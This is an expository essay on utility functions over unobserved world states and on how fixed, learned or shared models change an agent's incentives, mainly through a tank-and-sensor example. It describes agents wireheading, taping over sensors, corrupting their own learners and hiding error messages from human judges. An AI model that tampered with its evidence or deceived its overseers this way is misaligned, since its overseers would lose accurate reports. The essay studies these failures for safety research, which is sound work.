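# Fixed and learned world models as the basis for utility over hidden states

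## What does it mean to value states that an agent cannot observe?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that chooses actions, and a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Designers can define the function over things the agent observes, such as the score in a video game. They can also define it over states of the world that the agent never observes directly, such as whether a patient is healthy or whether a parcel reached the right house. The agent has to infer these states, so it needs a model, which describes, usually in probabilities, what the world contains and how observations arise from it.

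People could write down a fixed model for inferring hidden states from observations. The agent could instead learn a model, in which case its actions would help shape the model through the data they produce. Or the inference could use the mental models of the people whose values are at stake. Two models can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence, so the choice of model affects what the agent does even when everyone agrees on the utility function.

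### Histories and hidden states

The formal setting is an exchange in discrete steps. At each step the agent sends an action $a$ to its environment and gets an observation $o$ back. The history up to time $t$ is the full sequence so far:

$$h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t$$

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same definition, except that the agent may receive a numerical reward along with the observation. A hidden state is a feature of the environment that observations give evidence about but do not reveal. The letter $z$ stands for a sequence of hidden states from the start of the history to its end.

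The standard mathematical model of an agent that cannot fully observe its state is the partially observed Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes stays put or goes too far when it tries to move, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors. Its position is the hidden state. The process consists of sets of states, actions and possible observations, a reward for each action in each state, and two tables of probabilities: $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$.

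Since the robot cannot look up its position, it keeps a probability $b(s)$ for every place it might be. After each action and observation it revises these numbers by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old probabilities to account for the possible movements. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to the places where the actual observation was likely, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result is a posterior, the model's probabilities for the hidden states given the history.

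A small example from the same paper has four cells in a row, with a star marking the third. The robot can tell only whether it is on the star. The commands "east" and "west" work with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the robot the opposite way. If it runs into an end wall, it stays where it is. Suppose it is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. If it goes east and sees no star, the probabilities for those three cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it goes east again and still sees no star, they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now probably in cell 4, at the east end, although it has observed only that it is not on the star.

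### From a utility over states to a score for histories

Let $U(z)$ be a utility function over sequences of hidden states. The agent never gets hold of $z$, so it cannot evaluate $U$ directly. What it has is $h$. A model $M$ bridges the two by supplying $P_M(z \mid h)$, the posterior over hidden-state sequences, and with it a score for the history:

$$u_M(h) = \sum_z P_M(z \mid h)\,U(z)$$

To value a history, the agent multiplies the utility of each hidden sequence consistent with the history by the probability that $M$ gives that sequence, then adds the results. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) defines a utility of this form for agents that learn $M$ from experience.

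To apply the formula to the corridor, suppose there is a charger in cell 4, and let $U$ be 1 for every sequence that ends there and 0 for the rest. Consider the history in which the robot goes east twice and sees no star. Six sequences of cells fit this history, but only one ends in cell 4, with the robot starting there and bumping into the wall twice. That sequence has probability 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.27. The six together have probability 0.367, so the score is 0.27 / 0.367 ≈ 0.736.

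Suppose $U$ stays the same, but the model changes so that the robot's motor wires are crossed. "East" now moves the robot west nine times in ten, and "west" moves it east. The same history now scores 0.005, while the history in which the robot chooses "west" twice without seeing a star scores 0.736, up from 0.005 under the first model. The ranking has reversed, although the charger is in the same place and $U$ still rewards reaching it. A utility function over hidden states therefore specifies only part of an agent's goal, because the goal also depends on the model.

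A false belief can cause harm even when the goal is fine. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The way a model labels states can also cause harm. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two models that agree that state 1 is 90% likely and state 2 is 10% likely, but one stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the stored numbers would encourage opposite behaviour in the two cases. This is a simple form of the pointers problem, the problem of saying what a variable inside a model corresponds to in the world or in another model. Human values make the problem much harder.

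Textbook treatments can skip all this because they assume that the model is right. Kaelbling and colleagues also compute rewards from probabilities, and they note the oddity that the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the agent's probabilities come from a correct model of its movements and sensors, so the probabilities match its true chances of being in each state and give the true expected reward. That is a fair assumption for a planning problem where the designer supplies the model, but nobody has a correct model of the whole world.

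### The delusion box

Utility over hidden states is more complicated than reward, but interest in it grew out of a problem with reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it makes a clean test case. AIXI receives its reward as part of its observation, and an agent like this may find it easier to change the channel that delivers the reward than to change the world.

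Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and an inner environment. Each action consists of an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a program $d$, which the box runs on the observation that comes back. If the inner environment produces $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. Initially, $d$ changes nothing, but the agent may replace it with any program.

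Their first case is a reinforcement learner, an agent whose utility is the reward in its latest observation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box being there, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects when the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to show a constant reward of 1, it can expect at least $p$, even if it would get nothing in a world without a box. If it leaves the box alone it can expect at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously grants it a perfect reward in every world without a box. So it will use the box, at the latest, once

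$$p > p\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is two thirds when the honest reward is 0.5 and about 0.91 when it is 0.9. A higher honest reward raises the confidence that the agent needs to choose the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for $p$ to rise as high as necessary.

They compare three more agents in the same way. The goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 when its observations meet some goal, and its utility halves with each step of delay. It can program the box to show the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal. If that string takes three steps and meeting the goal without the box takes six, a one-eighth probability that the box exists is enough to justify using it. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for guessing its next observation correctly, so it sets the box to output something predictable.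 The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, will not use the box consistently, because its utility comes from ruling out candidate environments and a faked observation gives no information about the inner environment.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments", and Hibbard later remarked that the arguments are not complete proofs. The inequality for the reinforcement learner is short and hard to fault if one accepts the set-up, but the claim about prediction relies on rougher reasoning about how fast an agent learns. The argument for the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to eventually behave the same way.

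Everitt and colleagues give another, more everyday hypothetical in which a self-driving car discovers a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They also note that an agent can have a reason not to fake its observations. If the agent and its reward function share one observation, faking it may deprive the agent of information it needs. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can avoid that loss because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, but their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do have to blind themselves.

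One possible fix is to define utility over the whole history, including actions, so that it can penalise tampering. This is enough in principle. Everitt and colleagues observe that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function could reward only histories in which the agent follows that policy. But anyone able to write that reward function might as well program the policy directly. The forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that a utility of this kind "still only takes what the agent can see", and that an agent would exploit any flaw in the rules against tampering. It proposes letting utility depend on the program the world runs on, together with the agent's actions.

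Utility over hidden states is the normal kind in everyday life. Hibbard mentions that his dogs were out of sight as he wrote. He was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and their happiness mattered to him. He judged their happiness from his mental picture of them, so he had reason to avoid any delusion that would make the picture wrong.

Yet $u_M(h)$ is still a function of the history, and Everitt and colleagues point out that, in general, a reward computed from histories can capture any task that a reward computed from beliefs can. The advantage for the designer is that people can specify what they care about in the world, while the model determines how much a given history counts as evidence for it. The protection against delusion is then only as good as the model. Suppose $U$ is now 1 if the robot ends on the star and 0 otherwise, and the robot hangs a picture of a star over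 its camera as it drives east from its uncertain starting place. If $M$ includes the picture, seeing a star is no evidence of being on it, and the history scores 1/3, the probability that one move east ends on the star. If $M$ leaves the picture out, the same history scores 1.

### Predicting observations and interpreting them

So far $M$ has had one job, to interpret a history that has already happened. An agent that plans must also predict which histories its actions will bring about, and that takes a model too. Call the second one $N$. The agent then picks the policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, that maximises

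$$\sum_h P_N(h \mid \pi)\,u_M(h)$$

where $h$ ranges over complete histories. Here $N$ is the planning model and $M$ the scoring model. (The mathematics of maximising general utilities over histories is surprisingly young. Wyeth and Hutter, who extend AIXI beyond rewards and prove that an optimal policy exists for a broad class of such utilities, say that theirs seems to be the first rigorous formulation.)

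The same model may be used both to predict observations and to infer hidden states. In the office building, the robot uses a single map, with its tables of movement and sensor errors, to predict what it will see if it turns left and then to infer where it probably is from what it sees. Hibbard's agent likewise uses one learned model for both.

But nothing in the formula requires $N$ and $M$ to be the same, and in some designs they differ. In an early example, Ring and Orseau consider a prediction-seeking agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, while the predictions that earn it utility still come from its original, ignorant prior. A more practical example arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the case where the system's policy has access to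 the full state but the human judge sees only observations. The judge rates a sequence of observations by the return he or she expects, given his or her beliefs about the states that produced it. Those beliefs are the scoring model, and the policy can do well by producing observations that look good under them at the expense of the actual return.

The robot with the picture can end up in the same position if its planning model includes the picture and its scoring model does not. It can then predict that covering the camera guarantees it will see the star, which will raise its score to 1, while its real chance of standing on the star stays at 1/3. Moving east instead has an expected score of 1/3, so if the robot has a single move left, it will cover the camera. This is steering, which means acting to change the scoring model's estimate of the hidden state without changing the hidden state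 that the utility is about.

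## Which model can compute the posterior, and what does each choice make the agent do?

Adding the picture to the robot's scoring model would stop it from covering its camera. But someone still has to decide where the scoring model comes from and whether it may change while the agent runs. Four designs differ in how they handle this, and an agent with the same utility function in the same situation can behave quite differently under each.

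### The four designs

In frozen scoring, people write a scoring model $M_0$ that never changes, and the score of a history $h$ is $u_{M_0}(h)$. The planning model can still improve. Frozen scoring is the natural choice when people understand the environment well. Hibbard's example is chess, where designers can program a complete model from the start. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds Google's self-driving car, whose engineers defined its model in advance. He considers the physical world as a whole too complex and changeable to model in advance.

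The alternative is to let the agent learn the scoring model. Write $\lambda(h)$ for the model that a learning procedure produces from the history $h$. Hibbard's procedure picks the one program $q$ that makes $P(h \mid q)\,\varphi(q)$ largest, where the first factor measures how well the program explains the observations and the second is a prior that favours short programs. At time $t$ the agent has the history $h_t$ behind it and is considering longer histories $h$ that begin with $h_t$. Current-model scoring judges them all by the model learned so far:

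$$u(h) = \sum_z P_{\lambda(h_t)}(z \mid h)\,U(z)$$

Updated-model scoring judges each one by the model the agent would have learned from it:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P_{\lambda(h)}(z \mid h)\,U(z)$$

The two formulas differ only in a subscript. Hibbard's 2012 paper uses $h$ for both the history that trains the model and the history that is scored, so it is unclear which design he means. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he uses current-model scoring, where utility is a function of two histories. The present history supplies the model, and a possible extension of it is scored.

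The remaining design uses a single Bayesian prior $\xi$, which gives a probability to every environment $\mu$ that the designers allow for. Bayes' rule revises these probabilities as the history grows:

$$P(\mu \mid h, \xi) = \frac{P(h \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid \xi)}{P(h \mid \xi)}$$

The agent computes the posterior over hidden states within each environment and averages the results with these weights. This resembles frozen scoring because $\xi$ never changes either, but here $\xi$ is also the planning model, so any trick included in the planning model is also included in the model used for scoring.

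(All four designs take for granted that the agent can find the variable $U$ refers to in whatever model it uses. For a simple tank of water this is a tolerable assumption.)

### Learning inside a fixed model

An agent with a fixed prior can learn a lot. Suppose the prior gives equal odds to two hypotheses about the sensor on a tank. Either the sensor is sound and right 90% of the time, or it is dead and right 50% of the time. If the tank is as likely to be full as empty, a "full" reading makes it 70% likely that the tank is full. The agent now tests the sensor five times on another tank it knows is full, and gets "full" every time. A sound sensor would do this with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and a dead one with probability 0.03, so the probability that the sensor is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A "full" reading from the first tank now makes it 88% likely that the tank is full.

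The agent interprets the same reading differently after the tests, even though the prior has not changed. Before the first test, $\xi$ already determined what the agent would conclude from every possible sequence of results, and the tests only determined which of those conclusions applied. The agent learns by conditioning on the results while the joint probability distribution over hidden states, actions and observations stays fixed. Whether the model is fixed or learned is therefore a separate question from whether the agent learns.

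A refitting procedure such as $\lambda$ instead replaces the old distribution with a new one, which need not match the result of conditioning the old one on the same data. Hibbard's version also keeps only the winning program. If that program represents the sensor as sound, current-model scoring gives the agent no reason to test the sensor, because the model used to evaluate the test already rules out a fault.

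Conditioning has a drawback, which Everitt and colleagues describe for agents that infer a reward function from data that users provide. The agent never observes the reward function, so it cannot learn from experience how the data depend on it, and designers have to specify that link. The tank presents the same difficulty. If it is full half the time and nobody ever looks inside, a sensor that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time both show "full" half the time. The agent cannot distinguish them from readings alone, however many it takes. It needs something more, such as a prior that favours working sensors or an assumption that filling the tank makes it full.

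### A tank, a sensor and four actions

Now take a tank that is full with probability 0.5 and a sensor that is right 90% of the time. $U$ is 1 if the tank is full at the end and 0 otherwise. The agent takes one action and then gets one reading. It can:

- wait;
- fill the tank, which always works and costs 0.2;
- tape a picture of a full tank over the sensor, which will then always show "full";
- feed its learner false records, after which the refitted model gives 0.95 to "full" whatever the sensor shows.

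The false records might show the tank full on 95 days out of 100, with sensor readings unrelated to its state. A learner that treats these records as accurate will fit a model in which the tank is nearly always full and the sensor is useless.

Only filling changes the tank, so the true expected utility is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for filling and 0.5 for every other action. Any different ranking must come from the scoring model.

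Start with a single joint model that includes all four actions and their effects. If the agent waits, it expects to see "full" half the time, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. That reading would raise the probability of a full tank to 0.9, and "empty" would lower it to 0.1. The expected score is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

which equals the starting probability, as the law of total expectation requires. If the agent tapes the sensor, it is certain to see "full", but it would see this whether or not the tank was full. The reading is no evidence, and the score stays at 0.5. The false records fail for the same reason. The agent would write the same records in either case, so they cannot bear on the tank, and the sensor goes on working as before. That makes 0.5 again. Filling scores 0.8, so the agent fills the tank.

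### A frozen scorer with a better-informed planner

Suppose the people who wrote the scoring model didn't think of tape, so it treats taping like waiting, an action that changes nothing. The planning model does include tape.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts Ring and Orseau's delusion box by letting the state of the world $s$ determine the function $d_s$ that alters the agent's reward. The same notation works for sensor readings. Taping the sensor switches $d_s$ from a function that changes nothing to one that returns "full" for every input. The planner's model contains the new function, while the scorer's model still contains the original.

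If the agent tapes the sensor, the planner predicts "full" with certainty and the scorer returns a posterior of 0.9 given that reading, so taping scores 0.9. Filling the tank scores 0.8, and waiting scores 0.5. The false records also score 0.5, because the scoring model does not come from the learner. The agent therefore tapes the sensor and leaves the tank as it was.

In general, if the sensor is right with probability $r$ and filling the tank subtracts $c$ from the agent's score, taping scores higher than filling when $r > 1 - c$. A more accurate sensor therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to tape. If this sensor were right only 75% of the time, the scorer would give its reading less weight and the agent would fill the tank.

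The scorer could also be suspicious. Let it allow a probability $\varepsilon$ that tape covers the sensor, whatever the agent has done. Its posterior after a "full" reading is then

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1\,\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

which falls to 0.8 when $\varepsilon$ is one in seven. Any more suspicion than that and the agent fills. Honest readings lose credibility at the same rate, though, so the designers would be giving up some of the value of having a sensor.

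Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world with a similar incentive. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of that area. The agent sees four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. Everitt and colleagues compare these fakes to small pictures taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then going to the goal area.

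The human judge in *When Your AIs Deceive You* is also a frozen scorer. In one example, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages from the user. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training on the user's feedback teaches the assistant to hide them. According to the paper, the gap between score and reality closes when the judge knows the assistant's exact policy and reasons perfectly about how the environment works. A judge who knew that the tank agent always tapes would put the tank at 0.5 whatever the sensor showed. The paper reasonably calls this case unrealistic, since such a judge would hardly need to observe anything.

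### An equally ignorant planner

Suppose instead that the planning model also leaves out tape. The planner then predicts "full" only half the time after taping, the same as after waiting, so taping scores 0.5. Taping no longer scores highest, so the agent fills the tank, which has a true score of 0.8.

The loss appears when the agent can read the sensor before deciding whether to fill the tank. With a working sensor, this is better than filling straight away. Half the time the sensor shows "full" and the agent leaves the tank alone, which is worth 0.9. The other half of the time it fills the tank, which is worth 0.8, so the average is 0.85.

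But suppose a prankster taped the picture over the sensor that morning. An agent whose models don't include tape sees "full", assigns probability 0.9 to the tank being full, and leaves it alone, for a true expected utility of 0.5. An agent whose models include tape, and which saw the prankster tape up the picture, would ignore the reading and fill the tank, for an expected utility of 0.8.

The ignorant agent might also do the taping itself, because it expects 0.85 whether it begins by waiting or by taping and so has no reason to prefer either. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result for agents that can rewrite their own decision rules but plan as though they could not. Such an agent values a plan the same with or without a harmful rewrite, so it doesn't seek to harm itself but could do so by accident.

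This gap in the planner's model is also unlikely to last if the planner keeps learning. A model trained to predict observations will eventually learn that "full" always follows the picture. If the scoring model is still frozen then, the agent will start taping the sensor on purpose.

### Scoring with a learned model

Suppose an agent that uses current-model scoring has already learned a model that includes both tape and the effect of false records on its learner. This model scores taping at 0.5, as the single joint model does, and it also scores the false records at 0.5. The agent can predict that its refitted model would be 95% confident of a full tank, but it doesn't use the refitted model to make the present decision. Under the current model, the records are not evidence about the tank, so the agent fills it. The agent might later judge differently, which is a form of time-inconsistency,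 but that cannot affect a single choice. If the model didn't yet include tape, the agent would still fill the tank, because Hibbard's design plans with the same learned model and so its planning would leave out tape too.

Updated-model scoring evaluates the history with the false records using the model fitted to those records, which gives a score of 0.95 whatever the sensor shows. If the learner ends up with an accurate model after each of the other three actions, those actions keep their scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The agent therefore corrupts its own learner, as it would for any refitted probability above 0.8.

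Everitt and colleagues (2016) describe an extreme version of this. They consider agents that score each future moment by the utility function they will have at that moment, and prove that no policy does better than switching to a utility function that returns 1 in every situation. Their example is a chess program that makes this switch by using a bug in its text interface. The score of a history depends on both the utility function and the model, so an agent can raise it by tampering with the utility function, as the chess program does, or with the model, as the tank agent does.

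In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) tested simulated agents with a related flaw. These agents also learn a reward function rather than a world model, and they score the whole history by what they have learned by the end. The agent moves about a grid and has to find out whether it should become a banker or a doctor. It accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. Collecting the money earns a reward of 10 if "banker" is right, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 if "doctor" is right, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the agent asks neither parent, each reward function counts for half.

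In one run of the experiment, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked. The trained agent asks neither and goes straight for the money. It scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but only −0.1 by the reward function that either parent would have named. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a second agent, whose reward function was the one the mother would name if asked, whether or not the agent asked her. This agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. In another run, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The first agent walks over to ask the mother, although her answer never varies, and scores 9.5. The second agent goes straight for the money and scores 9.9.

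The rule "believe the first parent you ask" is harmless when the agent's prior holds that the parents always agree, with even odds on what they will say. Asking either parent then only reveals which of two worlds the agent is in, so the rule gives the same answers as conditioning on the prior that the agent plans with. Armstrong and colleagues find no difference between the two agents in this case. Updated-model scoring is also safe when refitting gives the same result as conditioning in the planning model. The false records break that agreement because they carry no information under the planning model, but the refit uses them as if they were accurate.

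In the table, the true expected utility is the probability that the tank ends up full, minus any cost of filling it.

| Design | Action chosen | Score the agent expects | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior that includes all the actions | Fill the tank | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Frozen scoring without tape, planner with tape | Tape the sensor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Frozen scoring without tape, planner without tape | Fill the tank | 0.8 | 0.8 |
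| Current-model scoring, model with tape | Fill the tank | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Updated-model scoring | Feed the learner false records | 0.95 | 0.5 |

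## When can an agent gain nothing by influencing its own beliefs?

An agent cannot expect to raise its score by changing the evidence alone if it uses the same joint distribution to predict histories and to interpret them. This is why the agent with a single prior gave both taping the sensor and the false records a score of 0.5, the probability it started with.

### The argument from total expectation

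Let $P(h,z\mid\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the history $h$ while the hidden states run through the sequence $z$. The agent scores each history by conditioning on it in this same distribution. Its expected score is

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,U(z)=\sum_{h,z}P(h,z\mid\pi)\,U(z)=\sum_z P(z\mid\pi)\,U(z)$$

The first step multiplies the probability of a history by the probability of the states given that history, which gives the probability of both together. The second step adds up over histories. What remains is the expected utility of the policy, with no posterior in it. (The posterior $P(z\mid h)$ doesn't need to mention $\pi$, because the history already lists the agent's actions.)

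So the agent can raise its expected score only by changing $P(z\mid\pi)$, the probabilities of the hidden states. Two policies that give each hidden state the same probability have the same expected score, even if they produce very different observations. Even if the agent expects to learn a lot, it can't expect to become more confident, on average, that the tank is full unless it expects to affect how full the tank is.

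Evidence still has value when the agent can act on it. If the agent reads a sensor before deciding whether to fill a tank, the reading affects the decision and therefore the tank's level, and $P(z\mid\pi)$ includes that effect. The agent then has a reason to keep the sensor accurate.

Other people may also act on the evidence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an AI assistant that works with a human and can interfere with what she observes. Interference destroys information, but it can also communicate something only the assistant knows, and the assistant sometimes does better by interfering. The assistant also has an incentive to interfere when the human takes whichever decision has the best immediate reward, because it can then learn what she prefers. That incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences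 directly. These results are consistent with the proof because what the human sees affects what she does, so tampering with her evidence can change the hidden states and raise expected utility itself.

### When the planner and the scorer start from different priors

The proof uses the same $P$ to predict a history and to interpret it. A scoring model that leaves out tape breaks this condition, but so does a much milder disagreement between the planning and scoring models. Suppose the planning model gives the tank a 0.7 chance of being full, the scoring model gives it 0.5, and the sensor is right 90% of the time under both. The planning model then gives a "full" reading probability 0.66. The scoring model gives the tank a 0.9 chance of being full after a "full" reading and 0.1 after an "empty" one. The expected score is therefore 0.628 with a reading and 0.5 without one. The agent would give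 up as much as 0.128 in expected score to look at the sensor, even if it could do nothing with the reading.

Economists study the same problem with two people instead of two models. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The bureaucrat already expects a benefit of 1.7 and the politician expects only 1.1, so it seems that any test of the project could only discourage him.

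But the politician can run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83, since he thinks a benefit of 2 is far more likely than 1. The politician gives the second result a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it only 0.6 and expects an average of 1.7, the same as before. Both are perfect Bayesians, and they agree on how the pilot works.

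Alonso and Câmara prove that examples like this are typical. A useful test exists for almost every pair of priors when the receiver's action equals the value he expects, there are at least three possible values, and the sender's payoff is a smooth function of the receiver's action whose slope is never zero. So under frozen scoring, an agent whose planning model has a different prior from the scoring model can usually gain by choosing which sensors to read, even if people describe every sensor correctly in the scoring model.

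### Updates that only look like conditioning

The proof also assumes that the agent updates by conditioning. Refitting on the false records is not conditioning, which is why it could raise the score. In practice, it can be difficult to tell whether an update is conditioning. Many reinforcement learning methods use a "soft" update, which shifts a system's baseline behaviour towards what earns more reward and penalises it for moving far from the baseline. The formula for this update multiplies old probabilities by weights and rescales them, as Bayes' rule does.

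In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) works out when a change in an agent's behaviour is literally a posterior update inside one fixed model. The change must be fully explainable as evidence reweighting the baseline, and the evidence must have arrived through a channel that the model contains. Even then, the updates determine only the relative incentives within each context, and the absolute rewards stay ambiguous. For an agent that scores histories, this means that the weights must be the probabilities its planning model gives to what it observed, rather than just having the right mathematical form.

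### A payment for being confident

The last step of the proof works because the score is linear in the posterior, with each probability multiplied by a fixed utility. Suppose instead that designers want their agent to be sure of its work, so they give it a score of 1 if its final probability that the tank is full is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The prior is 0.5, and for now the agent can't touch the tank but can choose what the sensor reveals.

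If the sensor reveals nothing, the probability stays at 0.5 and the agent earns nothing. A perfect sensor takes the probability to 1 half the time, so the agent earns 0.5 on average. The agent earns more with a less accurate sensor that shows "full" for every full tank and for a quarter of empty tanks. This sensor shows "full" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the posterior is then 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, which is just enough to earn the reward. The agent therefore earns 0.625 on average.

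No other sensor can do better, because the posteriors have to average 0.5 and so can't reach 0.8 more than 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 of the time.

The agent knows that the sensor reads "full" for a quarter of empty tanks, and it correctly assigns a probability of 0.8 to the tank being full after a "full" reading. The tank is full half the time whichever sensor the agent picks.

The reward for confidence can also change what the agent does to the tank. Suppose the agent can either choose a sensor or fill the tank, and filling reduces utility by 0.4. Under ordinary expected utility, the agent fills the tank, because filling gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and choosing a sensor gives 0.5. With the reward for confidence, filling still gives 0.6, but the flawed sensor gives 0.625. The agent therefore chooses the flawed sensor and leaves the tank alone, even though it uses a single correct joint distribution for both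 planning and scoring.

The calculation comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the result honestly. An investigation that settles the question leads to a conviction 30% of the time. But one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones leads to a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows why the prosecutor designed it that way.

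Their general method is to plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior and find the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of that curve at the prior is the best payoff the sender can get. For the tank, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.8, and its height at the prior is 0.625. If the payoff is itself a straight line, as it is with expected utility, the curve coincides with it and the sender has nothing to gain.

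Designers can introduce a threshold without meaning to. An agent that treats the most probable state as certain has a threshold at 0.5. If the prior for a full tank is 0.4, a suitably blurred sensor can make "full" the more probable state almost 80% of the time. Rewards computed from an agent's beliefs can be nonlinear in many other ways.

### A guarantee by the agent's own lights

The $P$ in the proof is the agent's own distribution, and the proof does not require it to be accurate. Suppose that flipping a switch on the wall reduces utility by 0.05 and that, in the agent's model, the switch opens the tank's inlet. In fact the switch is wired to the display and makes it show "full". The agent assigns an expected utility of 0.95 to flipping the switch and 0.8 to filling the tank by hand, so it flips the switch. The true expected utility of doing so is 0.45. The display then shows "full", much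 as the agent expected, so the agent has little reason to suspect that its model is wrong.

An onlooker could not tell this apart from steering, which the theorem rules out only when it is deliberate. The agent may find a way to check whether the switch controls the display if the prior gives that possibility some weight, but if the prior gives it zero, conditioning will never raise it.

The theorem also takes $U$ as given. Sensors and reward channels are part of the world, so a utility function over states can reward tampering with them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the example $u(s)=d_s(u'(s))$, where $u'$ produces an honest reward and $d_s$ is how the sensor changes it in state $s$. This is a valid function of the state, and it is highest where the sensor always reports the maximum. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that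 an agent which plans optimally over its Bayesian beliefs will rewire its reward if doing so yields more than any genuine reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a simpler version for agents that maximise observed reward, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner does. Such agents can have entirely accurate beliefs about what they are doing.

Training also doesn't always find the best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on two tasks where agents could refill a bounded signal for satisfied needs. Solving the task was optimal at every setting the paper checked, yet the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for refilling the signal restored task-solving. This evidence is limited, because it covers only two tasks and the signal was not a posterior over hidden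 states. Still, a proof that an agent gains nothing by steering its beliefs doesn't guarantee that a trained agent won't steer them.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues ask the same question about agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. They define a learning process $\rho$ very broadly, as any rule that gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ after a complete history $h$. With a prior $\xi$ over environments $\mu$, the process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a distribution $\eta$ over reward functions for each environment such that, for every $R$ and $h$,

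$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The environment determines how likely each reward function is, and the agent only has to find out which environment it is in.

The weaker property concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$ be the average reward function after $h$. The process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expected value

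$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is *riggable*. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, by the argument from total expectation: if the first formula goes into the second, the histories sum out and leave only the probabilities of environments at $h_m$, which no future action can alter.

The three classes are easy to see in a one-step version of the banker-or-doctor example. A child asks one parent and believes the answer. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 whatever happens, and the doctor's gives 1.

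If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about the right career and either parent will reveal it. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

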